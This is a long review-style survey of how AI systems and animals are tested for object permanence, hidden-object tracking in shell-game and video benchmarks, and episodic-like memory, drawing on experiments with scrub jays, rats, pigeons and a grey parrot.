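The likelihood of a result under a hypothesis is its probability if the hypothesis is true. Suppose an agent with object permanence and an agent following the last-seen rule would each pass 95% of ordinary trials. A pass then has the same likelihood under both hypotheses, and so does a failure. After a hundred ordinary trials, we know no more about which agent we have than we did at the start.

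Now suppose that on some trials the last-seen place is wrong, so an agent following the rule passes only 10% of them, while an agent with the ability passes 90%. A pass is nine times as likely with the ability as with the rule, so each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the ability by 9. Each failure divides them by 9. If we started with even odds, three passes would make them 729 to 1, while two passes and a failure would make them 9 to 1.

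This multiplication assumes that each trial provides separate evidence. Ten near-copies of one layout may provide little more evidence than one trial, because an agent using some other rule that happens to work in that layout would pass all ten.

Only the few chick tests could expose the last-seen rule, but their scarcity can't fully explain why the second team missed it, since one imitator failed every task on which the rule did not work. On the figures above, ten such failures would favour the rule by more than three billion to one. The second team never compared the ability with the rule. The layout did not record whether the last-seen place was the right one, so it could not connect these failures. The other imitator passed a quarter of the exposing tasks, and the second team attributed its pattern to a slight bias to the left.

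Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tasks that expose an imitator when an agent does well on everything else. It would be more direct to add a feature that marks the trials on which the last-seen rule fails, because an imitator's failures would then correlate with that feature. But researchers can add such features only for rules they have thought of. For example, odds of 729 to 1 against the last-seen rule are not evidence against the possibility that an agent heads for the largest wall.

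### Layouts since 2025

Tešić and colleagues later found something similar when they used measurement layouts to analyse the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams submitted AI agents for tests of cooperation in 51 unfamiliar scenarios. Because they had recorded which scenarios demanded cooperation, they could estimate each entry's cooperative abilities separately from its chance of doing well when no cooperation was needed. The top entries stood out on the second measure, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. The contest's organisers had reported that the winner used fixed behaviour written for particular environments.

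In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), layouts predicted language-model agents' scores about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The agents were tested in social situations where their interests partly conflicted. The paper shows profiles only for agents whose layouts explained at least 35% of the variation in scores on new tests.

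Tešić and colleagues argue that layouts are still worth having, because the weights in a regression depend on the mix of tasks used to fit it, whereas an ability should stay the same when the tasks change. That is an advantage if the layout's formulas are roughly right, but they were not for the agent that could do only cup tasks.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiled six Google and OpenAI models using 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question required various abilities. Object permanence was the weakest of eight dimensions on average, scoring 0.29 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5.59 for semantic memory. The models correctly answered about 46% of the questions that required object permanence.

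This result isn't enough to conclude that the models can't keep track of hidden objects. Permanence was the hardest dimension to separate from the others. Its estimate correlated at up to 0.73 with that of another ability, so the same answers could fit a model with better permanence and a different weakness. The questions also came from existing benchmarks, and no agent had to watch an object disappear in an arena and then go and find it.

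Prunty and colleagues checked their method on 20 synthetic agents, and the estimated permanence levels correlated at 0.84 with the true ones. This was an easier test than the one Burden and colleagues ran, because the same formulas generated the answers and recovered the abilities. As Prunty and colleagues acknowledge, the result shows that the method can recover abilities if its assumptions hold, but not that real AI systems fit those assumptions.

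### Signature testing

This kind of layout uses only whether the agent passed. Where the agent went when it failed can be just as useful, as with the dogs that kept choosing the box beside the container. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend making such patterns the main object of study in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They contrast this with success testing, which checks only whether the subject can solve a problem and so leaves rival explanations open. In signature testing, researchers look for the characteristic traces of a process. A 2015 conference abstract, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, lists these traces as the process's limits, errors and biases.

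Suppose the household robot watches someone put the drill in a bag, carry the bag past a row of eight cupboards, leave the drill inside one of them and show that the bag is empty. The robot sometimes opens the wrong cupboard or looks somewhere other than the cupboards. Different processes should lead to different mistakes.

| What guides the robot | Where it should tend to go when it is wrong |
|---|---|
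| The place where it last saw the drill | The bag |
| General knowledge of where tools belong | The cupboard with the other tools |
| A record of an earlier trial | The cupboard that held the drill last time |
| Tracking with an imprecise sense of position | A cupboard next to the right one |

If the robot succeeds on 60% of trials and most of its mistakes are one cupboard away from the correct one, those results together are better evidence of tracking than the success rate alone. Signature testing therefore lets experimenters credit a subject with an ability that it uses imperfectly. It also works on a subject that passes every trial, since the experimenter can add cupboards or objects until the subject makes mistakes.

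*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* makes a similar recommendation in response to the dispute over associative learning. A sufficiently powerful form of associative learning could explain success on the standard tests of whether animals understand cause and effect. The paper advises researchers to consider a wider range of possible processes and test for the errors, biases and limits of each, rather than run more studies aimed at rejecting the associative explanation.

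In *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, Howard and Barron point out that comparative psychologists have mostly studied what animals can do and neglected what they can't. They attribute this partly to practical difficulties and problems with publication.

The main objection to signature testing is that different processes can make the same errors. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 biases known from research on human decisions, and found every bias in at least some of the models. The shared biases alone don't show whether the models reason as people do or learned the biases from text written by people who have them.

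This weakens the method, but an error can still be good evidence when more than one process produces it. If a robot that tracks imprecisely makes 60% of its mistakes at a neighbouring cupboard, and a robot that guesses makes only 20% of its mistakes there, each such mistake favours tracking by three to one. If both figures were 60%, the mistake would favour neither explanation. The researcher therefore has to work out which mistakes the rival processes would produce, as well as which ones the proposed ability would.

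The absence of a human or animal signature is even weaker evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against dismissing an ability because a machine does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. A robot that writes down exact coordinates may never confuse neighbouring cupboards, however many there are, but it could still keep an accurate record of where the drill is.

AI researchers seem to have adopted signature testing less than measurement layouts, at least under that name, but the two could be combined. A layout could predict which cupboard the robot opens first instead of only whether it passes. Searching the empty bag would then show that a robot was following the last-seen rule, whereas a record of passes and failures would count that search as another miss.

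## Tracking hidden objects in video: impossible events and the shell game

Steering problems made many of the Animal-AI results hard to interpret. Showing a model a video avoids these problems, because the model only has to watch and perhaps answer a question. Two kinds of video test come from work on infants and animals. One adapts looking-time experiments, in which infants looked longer at impossible events, and the other is the shell game.

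### Prediction error as surprise

A video model doesn't choose how long to look, so researchers measure how badly it predicted what it saw. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this with V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. Its encoder turns frames into numbers that summarise their content. Its predictor takes the encoding of the frames so far and predicts the encoding of the next ones. The model's surprise at time t is the total difference between the prediction and what followed:

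surprise(t) = Σ |predicted encoding − actual encoding|

The researchers then compare the average surprise over two matched clips. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in the possible clip, but never reappears in the impossible one. The model passes if the impossible clip has the higher average, so guessing scores 50%.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Copies of the network with random weights scored close to 50% on IntPhys, so crude visual differences between the clips can't explain V-JEPA's success there. A smaller V-JEPA model beat the random networks on object permanence in all three benchmarks, but not reliably on clips in which one solid object passed through another.

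*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) followed within months and is a harder benchmark. Its 1,416 clips have realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods when objects are out of view. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or carries straight on. The ball should change course only if the brick is there. A model that always gives a higher surprise score to a change of course will therefore get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong.

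| System | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

The models' figures are the best of several runs. People also had the harder task, since they judged each clip on its own, while the V-JEPA models only had to rank two. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that training simple classifiers on the internal activity of several video models raised accuracy on IntPhys 2 only to between 55% and 68%.

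### What else raises prediction error

Sets of four are needed because prediction error depends on much more than physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at the height of the platform or continuing to fall. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform beneath it. The gap clips alone would have suggested that the model had learned that unsupported objects fall, even though its error was also higher for a ball landing normally than for one passing through the solid platform. A fixed threshold for classifying clips as impossible wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips.

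A model can also get credit for surprise in the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible in 150 pairs of clips. They tested an early version of a V-JEPA model that they had trained on video from young children's head cameras. The score for the whole picture disagreed with the score for the marked area on 28.7% of pairs. On 19 pairs, the whole-picture score was right but the marked-area score was wrong.

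In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 still represents an object once it is hidden. They hid a moving ball and compared the predictor's output for the hidden region with encodings of two versions of the scene, one with the ball still there and one with the ball gone. At first, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes, but about 0.3 seconds later this had fallen to zero. Yet the same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys.

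The time limit depends on the set-up. When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, this version of the model kept track of the ball for about 1.1 seconds. After a little more training on scenes with balls in boxes, it always predicted that the ball was still in the box, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But training on scenes without boxes also raised the score, so a better IntPhys score is poor evidence that a model has learned to keep track of hidden objects.

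Models that generate video have a related weakness in predicting what happens next, even when nothing is hidden. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and one just past it. The best model produced the right outcome for both images in 18.3% of pairs. Guessing would score 25%, and always showing the same outcome would score zero. The best score rose to 73.7% when the instructions included the correct outcome, so the models could often depict the outcome but could not predict it from the image.

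Even a reliable surprise score would not show that a system can use a hidden object's location to decide what to do. Suppose the household robot opens a cupboard, the drill is missing, and its video model registers a large error. The robot has detected that something is wrong, but it may have no information about where else to look. The error also comes after the robot has already chosen which cupboard to open, so it can't guide that choice.

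Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA predicts only as an observer, without taking actions into account. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one of several newer models that do account for actions. It predicts what will happen in small simulated environments, and the model's prediction error rises when an object teleports. But this error is still a measure of surprise. To test whether a system can locate a hidden object, an experimenter has to make it choose a place.

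### Five swaps by hand

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups two at a time. The viewer has to say where the ball ends up. This is a state-tracking problem, in which each event changes the current state according to a rule:

new position = swap(previous position)

When two cups swap places, a ball under one of them moves to the other's position. Otherwise the ball stays where it is. Here is a game with three cups and five swaps, in which the ball starts in the middle.

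| Swap | Places exchanged | Where the ball is | Where a viewer who missed swap 1 thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left and middle | Left | Middle |
| 2 | Middle and right | Left | Right |
| 3 | Left and middle | Middle | Right |
| 4 | Left and right | Middle | Left |
| 5 | Middle and right | Right | Left |

The second viewer followed four swaps correctly but still got the answer wrong. Following later swaps correctly can't fix the mistake, because if the viewer's guess and the ball's actual position differ before a swap, they still differ after it. Missing swap 2 would not have changed the answer, since the ball didn't move in that swap.

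A viewer who guesses among three cups is right one time in three. If every swap is equally likely to involve any of the three pairs of cups, a viewer who misses exactly one swap is also right one time in three, because the missed swap has a one in three chance of not moving the ball. A viewer who scores at chance may therefore have followed all but one of the swaps.

Long games are a much stricter test than short ones. If a viewer catches each swap with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score over n swaps is pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)/3. A viewer with p = 0.9 scores about 73% on five swaps but only 34% on fifty. To score 99% on fifty swaps, the viewer can miss only about one swap in 3,300.

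### Griffin and the pompoms

Pailian, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability*, tested Pepperberg's grey parrot Griffin, 21 children aged 6 to 8 and 21 university students on a harder shell game. The experimenter covered two, three or four pompoms of different colours, each with its own cup, and made up to four swaps (three for the children). After the swaps, the experimenter held up a matching pompom to show which colour to find. Jaakkola argued that an animal might succeed in simpler shell games by keeping its eyes on one cup. That wouldn't work here, because any of the colours might be the target.

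Griffin scored above chance in every combination of cups and swaps. He did about as well as the adults, or better, except with four cups and three or four swaps. With four cups and three swaps, he was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The children's estimated range for that condition went up to 60.8%. Griffin had watched people perform three example trials and had practiced only the simpler shell game.

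The experimenter touched all the cups before Griffin chose, so he couldn't just pick the one touched last. The reward was a piece of cashew handed over afterwards, so there was no food under the cups to smell. But the person moving the cups could have known the answer and cued him. Pailian and colleagues reply that parrots can't follow a person's gaze at that distance, but that wouldn't rule out other cues.

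Griffin's mistakes are better evidence. A second experiment always used four cups and four swaps, but the pompom he had to find moved between zero and four times.

| Times the target moved | Correct choices (12 trials each) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 58% |

The pattern suggests that Griffin updated the positions but sometimes made mistakes. If the experimenter had been giving away the answer, the number of times the target moved shouldn't have mattered. If Griffin had been forgetting over time, he should have done equally badly in every row. And if he had always chosen the target's original place, he would have failed whenever it moved just once. With one bird and 12 trials per row, though, the exact percentages mean little. Griffin also knows some colour words, so he might have rehearsed them silently, which the adults could not easily do because they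 had to repeat digits aloud.

### VET-Bench

AI models can do well on some shell-game videos without following the cup. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) examined the cup games in the Perception Test, a benchmark of real videos, and found that some cups were transparent and others looked different from one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set of games, but 31% on the 65 videos with three matching opaque cups and at least one swap. Another benchmark, VideoReasonBench, drew arrows on the frames to show which cups were changing places.

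Liu and Lee released VET-Bench in March 2026 to remove these cues. In 50 of its videos, one of three cups hides a ball, and in the other 50, one of three face-down cards is the queen. Each video has five swaps. Once the ball is under a cup or the queen is face down, the objects look identical and there are no arrows, so no single frame can show which object is the target or which two are swapping. Each swap takes two seconds, so even a model that receives one frame per second has enough information to follow it.

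Every general model that Liu and Lee tested scored close to one in three. Most models were almost perfect when there were no swaps, so they could see the ball and understand the question. Accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. The Gemini 3 models, however, often failed even without swaps. They identified the right cup at the start and then described a series of swaps that never happened. They were nearly always right when asked where the ball had started.

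Liu and Lee trained Molmo2, an open model that can follow objects in video, to write down the ball's coordinates every half second before answering. After training on 300 text examples, its accuracy rose from near chance to 91%.

By October 2026, some general models could solve these games without such special training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Ask About the Right Moment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the cup videos and 96% of the card videos, and that GPT-6.1 solved all of them. GPT-6.1 also scored 92.5% on 107 real cup games from the Perception Test that Liu and Lee had filtered to remove visual cues. It scored 91.3% when Yang and colleagues mirrored those videos, so it was probably not relying on memorised answers. The open models they tested without special training still scored near chance.

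### Running out of layers

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* that models that see every swap still lose the ball because they have too few serial steps. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. To compute the ball's position after the third swap, it needs the position after the second, which depends on the first. A result computed in one layer is normally available only to the layers above it, so each update has to happen in a higher layer than the one before. A longer video adds more swaps without adding more layers.

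A model can do more steps of computation by writing out its reasoning, because each word it writes becomes input for another pass through its layers. If it writes that the ball is now on the left, it can use that position when it works out the next swap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 30% on the five-swap cup videos when it answered directly and 84% when it reasoned in text first.

Ye and colleagues' RecurrentVLM gets the extra steps without writing text. In an ordinary transformer, each layer looks up information about earlier frames in a cache computed from that layer's inputs. Ye and colleagues modified Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to compute the cache from the layer's outputs instead. A layer can then read its last result, combine it with the current swap and store the object's new position. It does this once every two frames, or four times a second in the cup videos, so the number of possible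 updates grows with the length of the video.

| System | Cup videos, 5 swaps (%) | Cup videos, 16 swaps (%) | Shell games, 50 swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84 | 78 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the games | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM, same training games | 100 | 91 | 99 |

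RecurrentVLM also got all of VET-Bench's card videos right. The two trained models had seen at most 8 swaps per cup or card video and 30 per shell game. The 50-swap games show each swap as a separate image, which is easier to follow than continuous motion, so the 91% on 16-swap videos may be a better guide to tracking in ordinary video.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for recurrence because the two models trained on the same kinds of games with the same feedback. VET-Bench alone would not have separated them. Qwen3.5-4B learned to handle five swaps without recurrence, so lack of depth can't be the only reason general models fail at five. This doesn't contradict Liu and Lee's proof that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve arbitrarily long games with five or more objects unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof doesn't cover games with three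 cups.

Evidence from inside the models supports the argument for longer games. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from each layer. Without recurrence, the position appeared about one attention layer higher for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps no layer contained it. With recurrence, it appeared in the same layer throughout games of 100 swaps. When the researchers copied the stored state from one game into the middle of another, 98% of the model's later answers switched to match the copied game. This is very good evidence that the model answers from a running record of the ball's position.

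Recurrence alone was not enough, however. Ye and colleagues also trained the model to report the ball's position after every pair of frames. When they removed this feedback, its accuracy stayed near chance.

### What a specialist's score shows about other models

RecurrentVLM learned to track a hidden ball even though it is a small model, so failure at the shell game isn't inevitable for this kind of AI. This doesn't show that other models have learned to do so. It also doesn't show that RecurrentVLM would track a drill in a real house, because its cup and card training videos came from the same generator as VET-Bench. Success on generated videos may not carry over to real ones. The version of Molmo2 trained to write coordinates scored 92% on VET-Bench's cup videos but only 32.7% on the real cup games. GPT-6.1's success on real videos is much better evidence of a general ability than RecurrentVLM's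 result.

The specialist training can also lower performance on general video questions. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on such questions, the recurrent version scored 1.8 percentage points lower overall than the ordinary one. It was better at questions about the state of things after an action, but 7.7 points worse at putting events in order. Updating an object's position seems to overwrite some information about earlier events.

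Another solution is a separate tracking program, but it works only if the language model relies on its output. Yang and colleagues had such a program follow every cup, while a language model identified which cup the ball went under. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved every VET-Bench cup video when it answered from the tracker's written record alone. When it was also given the shuffled video, its accuracy fell to 38%, because it relied on its own interpretation of the video instead.

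### From watching to moving

In all these tests, the video determines what the model sees. A robot has to keep the cups in sight itself, and if it turns away during one swap, it is no better off than the viewer in the worked example. If it walks to the other side of the table, the left-hand cup is now on its right, even though nobody has touched the cups. The robot must update the ball's position for its own movement as well as for the swaps, and then reach for the correct cup. But it can also move to get a better view or lift a cup to check, which a model watching a recording can't do.

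An experimenter could test these demands separately by giving a robot the same five swaps while it stands still and while it walks around the table. Trials with transparent cups would show whether the robot can reach the right cup at all.

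## Remembering a particular event: what, where and when, and unexpected questions

A household robot needs to remember particular events to answer questions such as which cupboard held the drill before lunch, or how long ago the fish went into the fridge. The shell game doesn't require this kind of memory, because a viewer can win by knowing only where the ball is now.

### Episodic memory and its animal version

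Endel Tulving first defined episodic memory by its content: events, when they happened, and how they relate to each other in time and space. He later considered the experience of mentally reliving the past its essential feature. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, use the case of Clive Wearing to illustrate how episodic memory differs from other kinds. Wearing, a musician, lost most of his hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, to a viral infection. He can still hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds.

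Nobody knows how to tell from behaviour whether a bird relives a past event. Researchers therefore test for "episodic-like" memory, which they define by what the animal can do. Davies and Clayton list three criteria. The first, content, is remembering what happened, where and when (what-where-when memory). The second, structure, is holding these details together in a single memory. Suppose the robot saw the drill in the left-hand cupboard and a torch in the right-hand one this morning, and the two swapped this afternoon. If it kept separate lists of objects, places and times, it would have a record of everything it saw but could not say where the torch was this morning.

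The third criterion, flexibility, is that the animal can use the memory in ways that were not fixed at the time of the event, for example by combining it with something it learns later. Most studies of species other than scrub jays have tested only content.

### Worms and peanuts

In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published the experiment that started this line of research. Scrub jays, which are relatives of crows, hide food and come back for it later. They prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but the worms rot. Clayton and Dickinson used hand-raised jays, so they could control what each bird knew about rotting.

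One group, called Degrade, began with at least four pairs of practice trials. The birds hid worms in one tray and peanuts in another, and could search for them either 4 or 124 hours later. The worms were still fresh after 4 hours but had gone bad after 124.

In the next trials, each bird hid one food in half of a sand-filled tray while a cover blocked the other half. It hid the other food in the other half 120 hours later, and 4 hours after that it could search the whole tray. Worms hidden second were then 4 hours old and good to eat, while worms hidden first were 124 hours old and rotten. Every trial used a new tray surrounded by a different arrangement of Lego bricks, so the bird could not rely on where it had found food in earlier trials.

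After one training trial of each kind, Clayton and Dickinson tested the birds. They removed all the food and replaced the sand before the birds searched, so the birds could not rely on smell or sight. Five birds in the group hid both foods. Four of the five searched the worm side first when the worms would have been 4 hours old, and all five searched the peanut side first when the worms would have been 124 hours old.

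The birds might have switched to peanuts because they forgot worms faster. To check this, the experimenters trained a second group, called Replenish, in the same way but always put fresh worms in the tray before the search. These birds never learned that worms rot. In the test, all of them searched the worm side first after both delays, so faster forgetting can't explain why the Degrade birds switched.

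For a third group, the worms were missing after 124 hours, as if another bird had stolen them. At the long delay, two of these seven birds searched the peanut side first, and the group searched both sides about equally. Finding the worms missing affected where birds searched less than finding them rotten did.

| What guides the bird | Worms 4 hours old, peanuts 124 | Worms 124 hours old, peanuts 4 |
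|---|---|---|
| Memory of the hiding, and knowledge that worms rot | Worm side | Peanut side |
| A liking for worms, without knowing that they rot | Worm side | Worm side |
| Sight or smell of the food | No preference | No preference |
| Going to the side it filled last | Worm side | Peanut side |

The last row is ambiguous, because a bird that went to the side it had filled last would make the same choices as one that remembered everything. It might do this because its memory of the more recent hiding was stronger. But the Degrade birds had little chance to learn such a rule. In their practice trials, they had hidden the two foods one straight after the other, in either order, so the side they had filled last often held rotten worms. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, reports that later experiments also ruled out the relative familiarity of the trays as an explanation.

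Other follow-ups tested structure and flexibility. Davies and Clayton report that jays searched correctly even when two hidings involved the same food and place and differed only in time. The jays also changed where they searched after learning something new about a food they had already hidden. According to *Why might animals remember?*, they revised their expectations when other food of the same kind turned out to have rotted at an unexpected rate. (They can also remember which other bird was watching when they hid food.)

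The same review describes jays that learned to search for worms after a long delay but not after a short one. This is strong evidence against explanations based on fading memory alone, because fading memory should make a bird less likely to search for the worms as time passes.

### Four trays instead of two

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis had suggested that jays might remember their favourite food well at first and then gradually forget where it was. With only two places to search, a bird that has forgotten where the worms are will often search where the peanuts are, and may look as if it has chosen them.

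In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) addressed this with a small replication, using data they had collected in 2013 and 2014. Each bird had four trays. It hid worms in one and pine nuts in another within about half an hour, and could not use the other two until it returned to search, 4 or 76 hours later. A bird that had forgotten where the worms were should search all four trays, whereas a bird that knew they had rotted should go to the pine nuts. Going to the tray it filled last would not help, because it hid both foods at nearly the same time and in varying order.

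Eleven birds started, but only four completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went to the worm tray first, which would happen by chance once in 256 tries. After 76 hours, one went first to the pine nuts, one to the worms, and two to trays that had never held food. Another four birds completed only the 76-hour test. Of all eight birds tested at 76 hours, three went first to the pine nuts, two to the worms, and three to a tray that had never held food. These first searches look much more like forgetting than a decision to go for the nuts.

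The total number of searches fits the memory explanation better. The birds searched the worm tray most after the short delay and the pine-nut tray most after the long one. In the first three minutes, they searched the pine-nut tray more after the longer delay, but did not search the unused trays more. Worsfold and colleagues take this as an answer to Suddendorf and Corballis, but the change in preference between the two trays was far from statistically significant.

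The birds' searches within each tray are also suggestive. Each tray had 14 compartments, and the birds had hidden food in only some of them. As the delay increased, the share of searches in compartments where they had hidden food fell from 54% to 24% in the worm tray and rose from 40% to 59% in the pine-nut tray. This pattern just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). A replication with four birds can't add much to the original result, but the four-tray design is clearly better than the two-tray one.

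### "How long ago" or "when"?

To choose correctly, the jays only had to know how old the worms were, which doesn't require remembering when they hid them. Similarly, someone who finds a cold cup of tea can tell that it has been standing for a while without remembering who made it or when.

This distinction led to a dispute about rats. Jonathon Crystal's group had shown that rats could learn to return to chocolate in a maze only after the delay at which the experimenters replaced it. William Roberts and colleagues suggested in 2008 that the rats might only be judging how familiar their earlier visit seemed. In their own experiment, one arm of a maze held cheese and other arms held less attractive pellets. What the rats found when they returned depended on the time of the first visit, how long ago it had been, or both. The rats succeeded only by using how long ago the visit had been, according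 to Live Science's *Can Animals Tell Time?*

Wenyi Zhou and Crystal replied in 2009 with an experiment that kept the delay constant, described in Zentall's *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025). A rat visited four arms of an eight-arm maze, three with ordinary chow and one with chocolate, and returned to the maze two minutes later. The chocolate arm held chocolate again in morning trials but not in afternoon trials. Rats went back to that arm more often in the morning. Because the delay was always two minutes, they could not have used it to decide whether to go back.

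A rat could still pass this version by using the time of the test, since it may have learned to return to the chocolate whenever it is tested in the morning. An experimenter can check this by letting the rat visit in the morning and testing it in the afternoon. Zhou (2009), in *Episodic-Like Memory*, reports two lines of evidence that the rats did remember the time of the original event. Rats can probably use either the time of the test or the time of the event, depending on which one the task rewards.

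An agent whose records have timestamps can get both answers by reading the timestamp and subtracting it from the current time. But it might instead judge a record's age by how many records it has written since. To find out which method it uses, the experimenter can move the robot's clock forward without adding any records. If the robot then treats the fish in the fridge as old, it is using the timestamps.

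Animals can also find food by learning a rule unrelated to the event. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards*, the chimpanzees associated rewards with particular locations. An experimenter who counted only the rewards they found could easily have credited them with what-where-when memory.

### Why the question should be unexpected

Zentall argues that even perfect recall of what, where and when would not establish episodic memory. Many people know that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, but none of them remembers it happening. Conversely, someone may vividly remember meeting a person without knowing where or when. Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, add that people are often poor at remembering when events took place, so requiring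 the "when" may hold animals to a higher standard than humans.

Training creates another problem, because after enough trials an animal may learn which details it will be tested on. It can then turn them into a plan, such as "go left", and follow it later without recalling the event. Hunter's dogs did something similar when they kept their bodies pointed at the light. Worsfold and colleagues point out that the scrub jays could not have settled on a tray while hiding their food, because they didn't know how long they would have to wait. But the jays had been through many trials and may have learned that the food's type, place and age would matter.

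Zentall's solution is to ask the animal about something it had no reason to memorise. He compares this to asking someone what they had for dinner last night. Most people have to think back, although someone who always has pizza on Mondays can answer from general knowledge. Storing information when there is no sign that it will be needed is called incidental encoding. Kunčická and colleagues cite a study in which both children and great apes remembered information better when they knew it might be useful.

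### Asking a pigeon where it pecked

An experimenter has to teach an animal how to answer before asking it an unexpected question. In 2007 Rebecca Singer and Zentall did this with pigeons in two separate stages.

First, a white light came on at the left or right, and the pigeon pecked it. The pigeon then pecked a triangle in the centre, which brought it back to the middle. Finally, it chose between a red and a green light. Red was correct if the white light had been on the left, and green if it had been on the right, so the pigeon could use the colours to report which side it had just pecked.

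In the second stage, the pigeons learned to choose vertical lines after a yellow light and horizontal lines after a blue one. The lines could appear on either side, so the correct choice didn't depend on the side. On occasional test trials, the triangle appeared after this choice, followed by the red and green lights. The pigeons correctly reported which side they had pecked on more than 71% of these trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

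However, the triangle had previously appeared only when a question about sides was coming, so the pigeons might have used it as a cue to remember which side they had just pecked. In a follow-up, Zentall and colleagues therefore required a peck in the centre on every trial of the second stage, so that this peck no longer signalled that the question was coming. The pigeons still scored more than 62%.

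The main weakness is the short delay between the peck and the question. Kunčická and colleagues note that short-term memory usually lasts seconds or tens of seconds, so the pigeons might not have needed long-term memory. Zentall replies that the delay need not be long. Someone who can't find their keys at the front door may mentally retrace the last few minutes, and that is still episodic memory. This seems right about the concept, but the pigeons may still have had the peck in working memory.

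A question also stops being unexpected if the experimenter keeps asking it. Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal (2024), in *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat*, warn that repeated training can teach animals that new experiences of the same kind will matter. In some rat experiments, the experimenters therefore ask each question only once. In one that Zentall describes, rats had learned to pick the third-from-last odour in lists of 4 to 11 odours. They then came across four odours while foraging in a maze, where the odours were irrelevant. When unexpectedly given a choice between two of these four, every rat picked the third from last. Both odours were familiar from the maze, so the rats could not have chosen correctly just by recognising one.

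### Eurasian jays and the marked cups

In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding*, Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024) used a longer delay. Seven jays first learned to watch an experimenter put a mealworm under one of four identical red cups and then immediately choose that cup. They only had to remember its position.

For the test, each cup had a different marker, such as a coloured shape on the front. The jays practised until they had chosen correctly five times in a row. The cups stayed in place during practice, so the jays still didn't need the markers. The experimenter then put five mealworms under one cup and sent the jay out of the room for ten minutes before it could choose. Meanwhile the experimenter removed the mealworms and rearranged the cups in a different part of the room, so that only the marker could identify the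 right cup.

Each bird took up to three such tests, on different days and with different kinds of marker. One bird refused to choose in one test, which left 20 choices. Jays that guessed would be right a quarter of the time, or about 5 times in 20. The jays did significantly better (p < 0.001), which implies about 12 or more correct choices.

Davies and colleagues then ran a control to test whether the jays had been deliberately memorising the markers all along. They hid the food, quickly rearranged the cups behind a screen, and let the jay choose. The jays kept going to the position where they had seen the food, even though the marked cup had moved, and they did not learn to use the markers over the five trials. This suggests that they normally relied on position, although a bird might notice both the marker and the position and trust position more.

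Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the test was only partly unexpected, since the jays had learned that a choice always followed the hiding of food. But the jays could not have foreseen that they would need the marker ten minutes later. The first test was the most unexpected, because a jay that had taken one test might pay attention to markers in the next. Performance didn't reliably change from the first test to the third, but with so few choices the study could easily have missed an improvement.

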